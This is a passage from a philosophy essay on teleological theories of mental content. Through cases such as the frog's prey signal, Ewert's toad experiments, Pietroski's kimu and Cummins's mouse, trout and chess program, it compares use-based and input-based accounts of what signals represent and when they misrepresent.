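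Inner consumers are harder to identify than bees following a dance, and a single signal may have several. Millikan holds that a frog's prey-catching system is the consumer of a visual signal that means frog food, but other philosophers dispute this.

### Oxygen, gravity and spiders

A follower needs food at the right place, but she also needs oxygen to reach it and gravity to read the angle of the dance. If content includes everything that past success required, our dance means something like *food at 190 degrees, and there is oxygen and gravity*.

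As with the bacterium, Millikan can exclude from a signal's content any conditions that stay the same whatever the signal. This reply is good because it follows from the mapping rule she already needs in order to explain new dances. Rotating a dance changes where the food has to be, but not the gravity that followers need.

Millikan's reply works less well for predators. Others have objected that on her theory a frog's signal would have to mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. A similar problem arises for bees. Suppose a spider waiting on the flowers at 190 degrees kills the follower as she lands. The flight could have helped her only if there had been no spider *at 190 degrees*. If we rotate the dance, the place that has to be free of spiders rotates too. So the condition *safe food at that place* varies with the dance just as *food at that place* does, and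 Millikan's reply does not exclude it.

The locked door raised a similar problem for success semantics, but Millikan is better placed to answer it because she does not need the content to guarantee success. She can say that food explains how following dances fed the bees' ancestors, while the absence of spiders explains only why nothing interrupted them. But she cannot exclude absences from content altogether. If an animal gives an all-clear call after a hawk has left, the call should mean that the hawk is gone. The difference is probably that coming out of hiding is a response to the hawk's absence, while flying to 190 degrees is a way of getting food. To say this, though, we need a way to tell what a response is for without relying on what the signal means.

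Withrington suggests adding to theories like Millikan's the condition that what a signal represents must be among the causes that lead the sender to signal. Finding food makes a scout dance, but the absence of spiders does not seem to. However, a scout that had met a spider at the flowers might not have returned to dance, so the proposal still has to distinguish what causes the dance from what merely allows it.

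## The frog and the fly: does the signal mean food or a small dark moving thing?

A frog that sees a fly turns towards it and snaps at it with its tongue. It does the same for many other small moving things, including some it can't digest. On Millikan's theory, the visual signal that triggers the snap means *frog food*, so a frog that snaps at an indigestible pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander thought the signal means something closer to *small, dark and moving*, which is true of the pellet. The frog has become the standard case for comparing theories of content, and biologists know a lot about how frogs and toads catch their prey.

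### Recordings from the frog's eye

A frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) started from these facts in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light, but this team wanted to know how optic nerve fibres respond to the kinds of things frogs eat or flee.

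They placed each frog with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and used a magnet on the outside to move objects around on the inner surface. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, and from the fibres' endings in the optic tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. They found four main kinds of fibre, which responded to sharp boundaries, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. Philosophers usually discuss the second kind, the convexity detectors, which behaved as follows. (An object one degree wide measured about an eighth of an inch on the hemisphere.)

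| What the frog saw | Response of a convexity detector |
|---|---|
| A dark object up to 3° wide, passing through | Yes, until it left |
| The same object, entering and then stopping | Continued for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended it |
| A dark 8° square, straight edge first | None |
| The same square, corner first | Good |
| A colour photograph of grass and flowers, waved about | None |
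| A fly-sized object moving across the photograph | Excellent |
| The same object fixed to the photograph, both moving together | None |
| An object lighter than its background | Almost none |

The results fit *small, dark and moving* as well as they fit *bug*, although Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The fly-sized object that produced the excellent response was not a bug. The frogs also lay still throughout, so the recordings could not show which fibres, if any, make a frog snap.

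### Worms and antiworms

Later experiments on toads came closer to identifying the signal that controls the snap. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert summarises work that he and his colleagues began in the early 1960s. They moved black shapes around a common toad at a constant speed, against a white background, and counted how often the toad turned towards the shapes. A strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, attracted the toad, but the same strip moving sideways, which the laboratory called an "antiworm", did not. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) report this as Ewert's main finding about what makes toads feed.

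The preference depends on whether the shape moves along its length or across it. A horizontal strip counts as a worm if it moves horizontally and as an antiworm if it moves vertically. Toads have this preference after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey, so they don't have to learn it.

T5.2 neurons in the toad's optic tectum respond most strongly to the stimuli the toad prefers. Retinal cells do not, so in toads, at least, the best candidate for the signal is in the brain and not in the eye. When a worm-like strip entered the part of the visual field that one of these neurons covers, the neuron fired faster and faster, and shortly after its firing peaked, the toad turned towards the strip. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed motionless. These neurons send their output towards the motor neurons of the jaw and tongue, and electrically stimulating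 the area makes the toad turn or snap with no prey in sight.

The neurons are selective because another region, the pretectal thalamus, normally inhibits them. When researchers destroyed this region while recording from a T5.2 neuron, the neuron fired in very strong bursts and no longer distinguished worms from antiworms. Toads with this damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer try to escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

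Ewert prefers to call the T5.2 neurons prey detectors rather than worm detectors. He defines prey as whatever toads try to catch in his experiments, and they try to catch black strips. By this definition a strip that moves like a worm is prey, even though no toad could live on it. His label therefore doesn't support Millikan, though it may seem to, because we can't infer from it whether the toad is wrong about the strip.

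### Four candidate contents

Philosophers have mostly discussed the frog and treated its signal as a response to small, dark, moving things, although the toad experiments show that shape matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals for the signal's content besides Millikan's and Neander's. Nicholas Agar argued that the signal means *small, dark, moving food*, because all of these properties helped cause the frog's detector to be selected. Manolo Martínez argued that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which makes the content something like *fly*. Marc Artiga has also defended this content.

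Three cases distinguish all four candidates. In the first, the frog snaps at a moving pellet, and in the second, at an edible beetle. In the third, an electrode makes it snap at a spot where a dead but edible fly happens to be lying.

| Content of the signal | Defenders | Moving pellet | Moving beetle | Motionless dead fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Martínez, Artiga | Error | Error | Correct |
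| Frog food | Millikan | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Small, dark, moving food | Agar | Error | Correct | Error |

The verdict on the beetle depends on taking the relevant kind to be flies rather than, say, insects. On Millikan's theory, the signal is correct about the dead fly only by luck, as a bee's dance is when it points to flowers the scout never found.

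Some philosophers think that no fact determines whether the frog's signal means food or a small dark moving thing. Daniel Dennett saw no problem in this. Papineau used to hold that content is indeterminate in any creature without beliefs and desires, but gave up this view in 2016. Bergman (2021) argues that the indeterminacy is tolerable in the frog's case because it resembles vagueness, and that we have good reasons to think human beliefs do not share it. He adds that the indeterminacy would explain why philosophers still cannot agree about the frog.

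Even if they are right, a frog is in error on all four readings when an electrode makes it snap at empty air. Only cases like the pellet, which most of the debate is about, would remain undecided.

### Properties that always occur together

In 1990 Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that natural selection cannot determine content. He assumed, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were then equally useful, because they were the same snaps. We can therefore say equally well that the frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things. If function determines content, then the content of the detector's signal depends on which description we choose, and the signal does not have that content in its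 own right.

The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the usual reply, which is that selection for a property is a causal matter. Elliott Sober had pointed out that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them helps a trait spread, as with the heart's pumping and its noise. Suppose every fly around a pond carries a harmless mite. A frog that catches flies also catches mites, but no frog ever lived on the mites. Selection therefore favoured the frog's detector for helping it catch flies, not mites.

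Fodor answered in 1996 with properties that are even harder to separate. Any closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and Fodor assumed that, by a law of nature, any creature with a heart has a kidney. Yet we can think about sides without thinking about angles, and about hearts without thinking about kidneys. Fodor claimed that no history of selection could be fine-grained enough to explain the difference between these thoughts.

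Defenders can reply that the two properties have either the same causal powers or different ones. Hearts and kidneys do different things, so they can play different parts in a history of selection even if every animal that has one has the other. If having three sides and having three angles have exactly the same powers, perhaps they are a single property that we think about in two ways. This seems good enough for a theory of what signals refer to, although it doesn't explain the two ways of thinking.

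### A whole chain of effects

Appealing to selection for a property does not help with a problem Neander raised in 1995. In her example, a mutation changed the shape of the haemoglobin in a population of antelopes. The new shape increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer summer pasture. They were better fed and more resistant to disease, and they left more offspring. We can't dismiss any of these effects as a by-product, as we can the noise of the heart, because each helped the new haemoglobin to spread. So it is unclear which one is its function.

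A frog's detector also has a chain of useful effects:

1. It responds to something small, dark and moving.
2. This helps the frog to catch the thing.
3. The thing nourishes the frog.
4. The frog survives and has offspring.

The thing's appearance explains the first step, and its nutritional value explains the third. Selection favoured the detector because of the whole sequence. This explanation does not depend on Fodor's assumption that the properties always go together. Even if only 60 out of every 100 small, dark, moving things near the pond were edible, each meal would still have depended on both how the thing looked and what it was made of.

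Saying that the consumer determines the content does not by itself settle whether the signal means food or a small dark moving thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we can describe the system that aims the frog's body as turning it towards frog food or as turning it towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan's notion of Normal conditions helps more in choosing between these descriptions. The prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, and its past snaps did this only when there was food where the frog snapped.

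Agar could object that the food also had to be dark and moving, because otherwise the frog would not have seen it. The reply about the bacterium's magnetic field works here too, because once the frog has snapped, the thing's colour makes no difference to whether the frog gets fed. Its size does matter, because the frog must be able to swallow it, but *frog food* arguably covers that already.

This answer depends on counting feeding, and not just catching, as the system's function. Papineau has a rule for such cases, which he illustrates with the heart. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. But if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may be in the lungs, and the heart may be working properly. Papineau concludes that the heart's specific function is pumping, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we divide the circulatory system into its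 parts.

This rule has no obvious implication for the frog. If a frog catches a pellet and gets no nourishment, one could say that the tongue did its job and the pellet was no good. The specific function of the prey-catching system would then be to get small moving things into the mouth, and on Papineau's formula the signal would be true of the pellet. But Papineau says the desire for water has the job of getting water into the body, so he could also say the prey-catching system has the job of getting food into the body. The rule seems to give Millikan's content only if we already describe the effect in terms of food.

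Carolyn Price claimed that every trait has exactly one correct function and proposed several principles for finding it. Berent Enç agreed that a theory of this kind needs determinate functions but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, raised problems for her attempt to show that functions are determinate. Artiga says in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and he offers a new version of teleosemantics.

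### What the visual system responds to

Neander's solution starts with the system that produces the signal. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. A visual system may respond to red things by going into a certain state, RED, and selection may have favoured the system partly because it does so. The system then has what Neander calls a response function, and RED represents red because the system is supposed to respond to red.

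In the frog's case, this excludes food. A frog's eye is not sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so a fly and a perfect imitation have the same effect on it. Ancestral frogs therefore never had a disposition to respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a disposition that no animal has. Selection did favour the disposition to respond to small, dark, moving things. The reason was that these things were often food, but Neander treats this fact as background, not as part of the content.

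Neander also needs to exclude the light that reaches the frog's eye, since the frog certainly responds to that. Simplified a little, her rule is that a perceptual signal R represents a condition C, and not a more proximal condition P, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

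The frog responds to a small moving thing by responding to the light that the thing reflects, not the other way around, so the signal represents the thing. We can't also say that the frog responds to food by responding to the thing, because *food* fails the first condition.

Price and Artiga have questioned whether this means-end rule is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Peter Schulte thinks it is, but argues that it gives the wrong content in some hypothetical cases and perhaps in some real ones, such as smell. The rule also may not fully avoid appealing to use. Responding to the thing benefited the frog more than responding to the light only because the frog could eat the thing, so the benefits of snapping seem to help determine which response was the means and which was the end.

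Neander's theory shows that a frog's signal can be false even if it doesn't mean *fly* or *frog food*, contrary to what some early discussions assumed. The signal is false if it occurs in response to something large and looming. The toad with a damaged thalamus that lunges at a hand is misrepresenting the hand, and a person who sees grey as reddish because of the surrounding colours is misrepresenting the grey. But when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet in good light, its visual system has done what it was selected to do, so on Neander's theory the frog has not misrepresented the pellet, even though it gets no food.

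Neander thought that scientists need this kind of content. In the usual theories of vision, the brain represents the visible features of objects, such as their shape and motion, before it represents what the objects are. It would be strange if the frog's visual system represented something as food without representing how it looks. *How Frogs See the World* similarly recommends judging the theories in this debate by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and not by our intuitions about frogs.

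A use-based theorist can meet part of this worry, because the consumer of a signal doesn't have to be a set of muscles. Papineau says that an edge detector in our visual system represents edges because further mechanisms use its output, in a way that suits edges, to build representations of whole objects. The frog's convexity detectors might then represent small convex shapes, while a later signal to the tongue represents food. The toad's T5.2 neurons would be a good candidate for the later signal, since they are connected to the motor system. Neander would still object that these neurons are no more sensitive to nutrition than the retina is.

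One could also keep the focus on the producer but replace causation with correlation. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares Neander's theory with a version on which a signal represents what it has the function of varying with, and finds that they assign different contents. Food can be more common when the signal occurs even if its nutritional value has no effect on the eye. The second version therefore at least makes *food* a candidate again, but it then needs another way to choose between the candidates.

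Another reason to look at correlation is that some visual cues to distance are correlated with how far away an object is but not caused by it. Todd Ganson argues that Neander cannot explain how we represent distance from such cues. A related objection is that tomorrow cannot cause today's thoughts about it. This is less serious, because Neander meant her theory to cover only perception, but it does mean that her theory cannot be a complete account of thought.

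### The kimu and the red flag

Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu in 1992 to show that use-based theories can assign contents that seem absurd. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu on the hill survive more often. The mutation spreads for this reason alone.

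Pietroski thinks it is obvious that B means *red*. On Millikan's theory, though, B's meaning depends on what made climbing useful, which was that there were no snorf at the top. B therefore means something like *no snorf there*, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Today's kimu might never have met a snorf, and might not recognise one standing in front of them.

Suppose someone plants a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf. The kimu see the flag, go into B and walk eagerly towards it. If B means *red*, they are right about the flag and see what they wanted to see, but they die because they know nothing about snorf. If B means *no snorf there*, they have made a fatal mistake about snorf.

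The kimu would walk towards the flag on either reading, so the test does not refute Millikan by itself. Variations on the test are more informative. Without the flag, B would give a kimu no reason to approach the snorf, and adding or removing snorf around the flag would not change what it does. On an ordinary hill, the kimu would not climb if everything red were removed, however safe the hill was. In all these cases, we can predict what the kimu will do from where it sees red, and also knowing where the snorf are does not improve the prediction.

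Millikan accepts that on her theory B means roughly *fewer snorf this way*. She replies that we should not confuse the property a signal represents with the property that causes it. A tortoise can think *chow this way*, she says, even though being nutritious is invisible and so could not cause a perception. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a causal theory of all thought. People have the concept of water, for instance, though they cannot see its chemical nature. But the tortoise example does little to make her claim about the kimu more plausible. Neander can say that the tortoise perceives a certain look or smell, and that any thought it has of food needs a different explanation.

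Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that we attribute beliefs and desires to make sense of what a creature does. In her view, wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red. This is doubtful, since people climb hills to watch the sun rise and nobody finds it puzzling. Millikan's reading also makes less sense of the flag case, because a creature that wanted to avoid snorf would be behaving very oddly if it walked into a crowd of them. We could explain this only by adding that the creature can't represent snorf correctly when the snorf are near something red. Making sense of behaviour may also be the wrong standard for a brain state like B if we want a scientific explanation of what kimu can see.

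On Neander's theory, B means *red*, because the mechanism that produces it responds to red and has never responded to the absence of snorf. The kimu therefore seem to be a problem for theories like Millikan's in particular and not, as Pietroski suggested they might be, for every theory that appeals to functions.

### Use, input or both

If use alone fixes content, the content of the frog's signal helps explain how well the frog does, because true signals mostly lead to food and false ones don't. The signal then represents something the frog can detect only through its usual appearance, though, and the kimu are an extreme case of this. If input alone fixes content, we can explain why the frog snaps at the pellet and ignores a motionless fly. But the signal is then just as true of the pellet as of the fly, so its truth can't explain why only one snap feeds the frog. To explain that, we have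 to add which small, dark, moving things are edible.

Millikan and Papineau once argued that an appeal to functions had to be an appeal to use, because functions are effects. If content depends on a signal's function, it depends on what the signal does and not on what causes it. Neander denied this, because responding to something is itself an effect that selection can favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea accepted the argument about functions in 2007 but pointed out that a theory can also appeal to other things, and he added the requirement that a signal carry information about its content.

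Shea requires a signal to carry information about the condition it represents. We can suppose that it does this if it makes the condition more probable. A frog whose signal occurred at random would snap at nothing in particular and only occasionally catch a fly. Its ancestors would have got some food this way, but only when there was food in front of them, so a theory based on use alone may have to say that the signal means *food*. Shea's requirement rules this out, because food is no more likely when the signal occurs than when it doesn't. This seems to be an improvement.

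But the requirement does not exclude Millikan's content for a normal frog, since food is more likely to be present when something small, dark and moving is. It does not rescue the kimu either. Suppose that 60 of the 100 places a kimu could go at dawn are free of snorf, and that 20 of the 100 contain something red, of which 18 are free of snorf. Then:

- P(no snorf) = 60/100 = 0.6
- P(no snorf | red) = 18/20 = 0.9

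If B occurs exactly when a kimu sees something red, B carries information about the absence of snorf. So *no snorf there* meets the requirement in the kimu's normal surroundings, and Pietroski's objection remains. The requirement limits what a signal can represent, but when a signal makes two conditions more likely, the requirement doesn't determine which one the signal represents.

Millikan has also come to give the producer a larger role. In 1989 she wrote that how an animal produces a signal is irrelevant to the signal's content, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she now rejects the view that only the consumer matters. She uses the producer to answer the objection that a frog's signal would have to mean *food that is not infected*. She says it could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something, such as a retinal pattern, that carried the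 information that the food was not infected, and she holds that there is no such pattern.

Whether this works depends on what it takes to carry information. Suppose 70 per cent of the things that produce the usual pattern on a frog's retina are food, and 95 per cent of that food is free of infection. The pattern then makes uninfected food about 67 per cent likely, which is presumably much higher than if the frog saw nothing. If that is enough for the pattern to carry information about food, it seems to be enough for uninfected food too. If Millikan instead requires the pattern to differ between healthy and infected flies, she should also require it to differ between flies and pellets, and the frog's pattern doesn't.

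A signal can also be true on the use-based reading and false on the input-based one, the reverse of the pellet case. When toads learn to associate a human hand with food, their preference for worm-like shapes breaks down. Ewert suggests that the tectal cells that drive prey-catching then respond more readily to other shapes, even those that resemble a predator. Suppose such a toad turns towards a large hand holding a mealworm. If the signal means *food*, it is true, and the toad gets its meal. If it means what the toad's visual system was originally selected to respond to, it is false, because a hand is neither small nor worm-like. Neander could avoid this result by allowing learning to give the system a new response function. But the toad learned to respond to the hand only because the hand brought food, so the new function would still depend on what the response did for the toad.

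## The mouse and the hawk: useful alarms that are usually false

A frog's signal that means *food* is usually true if most of the small, dark, moving things near its pond are edible, but an alarm signal can be worth having even if it is nearly always false. Cummins (1996), in *More about Error*, describes a field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks. This error is less serious than mistaking a hawk for a crow, and the mouse has to react quickly, so Cummins suggests that a fast system that cannot tell the two birds apart may serve the mouse better than a slower one that can.

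Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1 dark shape in 100 is a hawk and the rest are crows. Running for cover takes 1 unit of time and energy and always saves the mouse. If the mouse stays put, it loses nothing when the shape is a crow and 1,000 units when it is a hawk, an average of 10 units per shape. Running from every shape takes 1 unit each time, so it would be better than staying put even if only slightly more than 1 shape in 1,000 were a hawk. The results over 1,000 shapes, ten of them hawks, are as follows.

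| What the mouse does | False alarms | Missed hawks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Runs from every shape | 990 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Looks carefully, but recognises one hawk in ten too late | 0 | 1 | 1,009 |
| Runs from every hawk and nothing else | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The careful mouse makes one mistake in 1,000 and does slightly worse than the mouse that makes 990 mistakes in 1,000. Cummins also distinguishes the size of an error from its seriousness. A very small error about a mushroom can be fatal. Someone who confuses weight with mass may make a large error and still judge correctly which of two nearby objects has more mass.

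### What the alarm means

If the signal that makes the mouse run meant its most frequent cause, it would mean *crow*. It would then be true 99 times in 100 and false only when a hawk caused it, which is when running saves the mouse's life. On the crude causal theory, the signal means *crow or hawk* and is never false. On Dretske's strict definition, it indicates a dark shape overhead but not a hawk, and on the looser, probabilistic definition, it can indicate both hawks and crows.

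Millikan and Papineau would say the signal means *hawk*, because running helped the mouse's ancestors only when there was a hawk. The signal is then false 99 times in 100, which is no more a problem for their theories than the bee dances that were false seven times in ten.

Artiga (2014) gives a real example in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that sense moving air. When the air moves fast enough, the hairs set off neurons that make the cockroach take evasive action. Artiga thinks there is probably no predator on most of these occasions, but that the neurons' activity still means something like *there is a predator around*, because predators explain why selection favoured the mechanism.

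### Did selection favour the false alarms too?

Cummins objects that selection favoured the mouse's whole policy, including its tolerance of false alarms. Mice that ran from every dark shape did better than mice that stopped to look, so running from crows was one of the uses that helped the signal survive. If the correct uses are the ones that explain why mice still have the signal, then applying it to a crow seems just as correct as applying it to a hawk.

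Papineau answers that false alarms have no useful effects. A function is always an effect that helped, and a monkey that looks up at a cloud has only wasted effort. The same is true of the mouse. Over 100 shapes, running saves 999 units on the hawk and wastes 99 on the crows, so a mouse that runs ends up 900 units better off than one that stays. All of the savings come from the hawk, and the crows only add waste.

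Cummins himself notes that a mouse loses only time and energy when it mistakes a crow for a hawk, and that it is the recognition system as a whole that is effective. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, make a similar point about smoke detectors. A detector that gives false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but one that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm would be better still.

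Cummins could reply that the mouse cannot have the speed without the false alarms, because its visual system is fast only if it doesn't stop to tell crows from hawks. But a heart cannot pump without making a noise either, and the noise is not its function. The mouse would be just as fast on a day when no crows came, because its speed comes from skipping that step and not from the false alarms that result.

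Papineau's answer seems right, but it depends on the false alarms doing no good. If crows had also killed mice now and then, running from them would sometimes have helped, and the signal would mean something broader, such as *dangerous bird*. So we can't know which alarms are false without knowing what harmed the mouse's ancestors.

Cummins also argues that we can't distinguish accuracy from usefulness unless content is independent of use. But Papineau's theory does distinguish them. On his theory, the alarm is accurate 1 time in 100, but it is still useful because it saves the mouse an average of 9 units per shape.

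### The trout that sees too well

Light bends when it passes from air into water, so an insect flying above the surface is not quite where it appears to be from below. Cummins imagines a trout that compensates for this when it jumps. If we gave the trout a visual system that represented the insect's true position, but didn't change how it jumped, the more accurate representation would make it miss, because it would still be correcting for the old error.

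Something similar can happen with a watch. If a man's watch is ten minutes fast, he may learn to always subtract ten minutes. He will then be late if someone secretly corrects it. We still say the watch was wrong before it was corrected, because the numbers on its face have a meaning that doesn't depend on his habits.

It is less clear that the trout's signal has a meaning of this kind. On Millikan's theory, the signal means that an insect is where the jump will take the trout. The ordinary trout's signal is then correct, and the altered trout's is false because it sends the fish to the wrong place. Cummins can call the altered trout more accurate only if something other than the jump determines which position the signal represents. He may be right that something does, but the example depends on this and doesn't show it.

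Cummins's other trout treats small black particles as insects and swallows them. He points out that a digestive system that tolerates the particles requires fewer resources than a visual system that never mistakes them for insects. The case resembles that of the frog and the pellet, and Papineau can answer it as he does the mouse case, since the particles never fed a trout.

### Perhaps the mouse is right

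People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. McKay and Dennett point out that such people believe only that a car might be coming, and an empty road doesn't make that belief false. Similarly, the mouse's signal might mean *possible hawk*, which is true of a crow that the mouse has not had time to identify. Selection would then have given the mouse a cautious rule for acting on true signals.

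A use-based theory gives some support to the view that the mouse's alarm means only that there is a high enough chance of a hawk. Running from every shape was worthwhile because of that chance, which was the same when the shape turned out to be a crow. However, on Papineau's formula, the alarm's content is the condition that ensures that the behaviour achieves its end. If the end is to escape from a hawk, the mere chance of a hawk does not ensure that running achieves it.

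The two readings lead to different predictions if the mouse can weigh the alarm against its other needs. Suppose a shape appears while the mouse is eating something worth 50 units, which it will lose if it runs. If the signal means that there is a hawk, the mouse should run, because losing 51 units is better than losing 1,000. If the signal means that there is a 1 in 100 chance of a hawk, the mouse should stay, because it would then lose only 10 units on average.

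If the mouse took a second look before running, that would also support *possible hawk*, since there is little point in checking something already settled. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call, which fits *possible eagle* rather well.

But if the mouse runs whatever else it is doing, its behaviour fits both *hawk* and *possible hawk*. We could still choose *hawk* because Papineau's formula favours it, but we would have no independent evidence for the choice. Even *possible hawk* allows some error, because every alarm would be false on an island without hawks.

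### Beliefs that help even when they are false

The mouse's alarm is useful because it is sometimes true. Overconfidence is harder for use-based theories to explain, because it may help people when it is false. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution has favoured for their own effects. They rejected most candidates as by-products of useful systems or as cautious rules for acting, like looking before crossing a road. They kept only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of ourselves, our prospects and the people we love. In one study they cite, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for qualities such as intelligence and warmth.

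They also cite a 1994 study of gay men who had been living with an AIDS diagnosis for about a year. The researchers collected the data in the late 1980s, and two-thirds of the men had died by the end of the study. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and other predictors.

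The result does not show that optimism kept anyone alive. Some men may have accepted death because they could tell they were getting worse. Wilson and Lynn (2010) hold that useful false beliefs are common but that positive illusions are a weak example. Millikan, in *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010), questions whether even positive illusions qualify.

Suppose, though, that a man's belief that he will recover does prolong his life by reducing stress. If we ask what condition explains this benefit, as we did for the mouse, his recovery is not the answer, because the belief reduces his stress whether or not it is true. McKay and Dennett stress that such beliefs do not help *because* they are false either. Since the benefit does not depend on whether the beliefs are true, we cannot work out their content from it.

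Papineau answers, as he did for Cuthbert Coward, that the belief has a second function, which determines its content. In a newer example, people who overrate their social status become more enterprising. But if one of them enters a popularity contest to win $100, he will be disappointed. Similarly, the sick man may book a holiday for next summer, which he will get only if he recovers.

This works as long as the belief also guides actions of this kind. McKay and Dennett say that if an optimistic state affected only the systems that control the body's stress response, we would have no reason to call it a false belief. It would be simpler to say that evolution had adjusted those systems. We call it a belief because it also shows up elsewhere, for example in people's answers to questionnaires.

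### Perception that is always wrong

*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) considers perceptions that are wrong in the same way every time. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, all our experiences of colour are false but still useful. Someone who always sees her car as red can find it in a car park by looking for something red. If sugary things taste sweet to us and many toxic things taste bitter, the difference helps us choose what to eat, whether or not either taste corresponds to anything in the food.

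Mendelovici's original definition of reliable misrepresentation required only that most of the uses be false. Artiga objected that the cockroach's alarm meets this definition but causes no trouble for theories like Millikan's. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), Mendelovici accepts the correction and requires all the uses to be false.

The mouse was easy to explain because one alarm in 100 was true, and the theory could take the signal's content from those occasions. If experiences of colour are never true, their content has to come from whatever made them useful anyway, which was presumably the way surfaces reflect light. But then the theory implies that they represent this property of surfaces, and so that they are usually true. Mendelovici argues that such theories tie truth to some other kind of success, and therefore cannot allow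 for a perception that is always false but otherwise works well for generations.

Use-based theories can allow a signal to be false every time, but only temporarily. Artiga imagines that flies become extinct and toads go on snapping at other things. If a toad's signal means *fly*, it is now always false. But if toads live on something else for long enough, selection will give the signal a new content, and it will be true again.

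Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out the lasting cases but does not see this as a problem. If a signal represents whatever explains its selection, then obviously nothing can explain its selection without being what it represents. Mendelovici replies that a consequence can be obvious and still be unacceptable. On such a theory, we could prove that colours exist by noticing that our experiences of them are useful, without finding out what surfaces are like.

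Artiga thinks that scientists reason similarly. Some researchers have proposed that mammals evolved a tendency to fear spiders, and critics object that only 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Both sides assume that if we evolved to fear poisonous spiders, there must have been enough of them. But this comparison does not seem to help him. If poisonous spiders turned out to have been rare, the researchers would look for another explanation of the fear, without concluding that it must be an accurate response to some other property of spiders.

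Another of Mendelovici's examples is easier for a use-based theorist to handle. She suggests that we perceive heaviness as a property of the object alone, although we detect a relation between the object and other things. This would explain why people might expect something that is hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon. But perhaps the perception correctly represents the object as hard to lift *here*, and people then draw the wrong inference from it.

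Shea discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which an animal always represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away. As a result, it runs faster and survives more often. On Millikan's theory, and on Shea's own, the signal would mean that the predator is 30 feet away, if running at that speed was the best response to predators at that distance.

Shea defends this by comparison with decision theory. If a person's choices obey certain principles, decision theorists can use them to work out how likely she takes various outcomes to be. If she had chosen differently, they would have assigned her different probabilities. So she cannot systematically misrepresent her own probabilities unless something besides her choices, such as what she says she believes, also counts as evidence of them. In the same way, if the animal uses the signal only to run away, nothing makes the signal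 mean *20 feet*.

Peacocke's animal also throws stones, aiming at a point 20 feet away. Shea accepts that a second use like this could give the signal a second content, which might conflict with the first. But every stone would fall ten feet short, and he finds it hard to see how the two habits could evolve together. He thinks such conflicts may occur in human beliefs, but we have no reason to expect them in the simpler, unconscious systems his theory is about. He does allow that selection or learning can produce many false alarms in those systems.

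This seems a good answer for Peacocke's animal, but it would not obviously help with colour, even if we extended it to conscious experience. We use colour to find cars, choose fruit and notice that someone is ill. If all these uses depend on how surfaces reflect light, they do not conflict, so none of them gives us a reason to call colour experience false.

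## The chess program: the argument that use-based theories leave no room for error

Cummins's mouse and trout belong to a larger argument against use-based theories. He thinks that any theory that derives content from use will turn every supposed error into the correct use of a signal that means something else. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, develops the argument with a chess program playing white near the end of a game, with a king, a bishop and a knight against black's lone king.

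The program stores a position as an eight-by-eight grid, with each entry showing what is on the corresponding square. A routine called LOOK-AHEAD examines a line of three moves in which black's king goes into the corner, white's king steps back to avoid a stalemate, and black's king comes out again. (In a stalemate, the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, and the game is a draw.) These moves would leave the pieces as follows.

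| Piece | Current position | Position after the three moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black king | Row 1, column 7 | Row 2, column 8 |
| White king | Row 3, column 7 | Row 4, column 6 |
| White bishop | Row 2, column 6 | Row 2, column 6 |
| White knight | Row 3, column 5 | Row 3, column 5 |

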